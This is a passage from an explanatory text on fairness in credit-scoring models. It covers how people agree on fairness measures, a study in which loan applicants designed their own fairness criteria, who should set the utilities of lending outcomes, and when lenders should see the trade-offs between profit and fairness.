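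The experiment shows that people can agree on a measure without agreeing on utilities. The 31 who arrived at equal opportunity included supporters of all three answers about who benefits. Those answers differ only about people who wouldn't find work, and equal opportunity excludes those people from the comparison.

### Who should set the values

One way to choose the utilities is to ask the people affected, though they may not answer in terms of utility. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people without AI training, 12 of whom had previously been approved for a loan, devised their own fairness criteria for a credit-rating model. With a prototype and the researchers' help, they could adapt standard measures, combine them or invent new ones. One participant's measure was the chance that creditworthy foreign workers who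 had paid late in the past would get a good rating.

The participants' criteria covered procedures as well as outcomes. For instance, the prototype let them require that gender play no part in the model, which no comparison of average utility can express. A study of eighteen people can show how varied such views are but not how common each one is. Luo and colleagues also showed participants eight standard measures before they built their own, which may have influenced the results, although a pilot suggested otherwise.

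Choosing the utilities involves both a factual question and a moral one. Borrowers who have defaulted know most about how much a default hurts, and data on their later income and credit can correct for the cases that people forget or never see. Whether only good borrowers have a claim to a loan is a moral question, on which neither bankers nor statisticians have special authority. For a public agency, people who answer to voters should make that decision. A lender shouldn't set its applicants' utilities alone, because it profits if everyone treats defaults as harmless.

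A third question is how much profit to give up for fairness. *A Justice-Based Framework* offers no principle for deciding this and leaves the bank and the applicants' representatives to negotiate over a chart of the available options. In the paper's German example, most of those options would lose the bank money.

The order of these decisions also matters. *First-See-Then-Design* recommends looking at the trade-offs before choosing a policy, since a requirement that sounds modest may cause a large loss of utility. But a lender that sees it would lose 2% of its utility under maximin and more than 25% under equality has an obvious motive to favour maximin. Choosing the utilities and the pattern of justice before seeing these losses would remove that temptation. If the losses then give people a reason to reconsider, they can do so openly and explain why.
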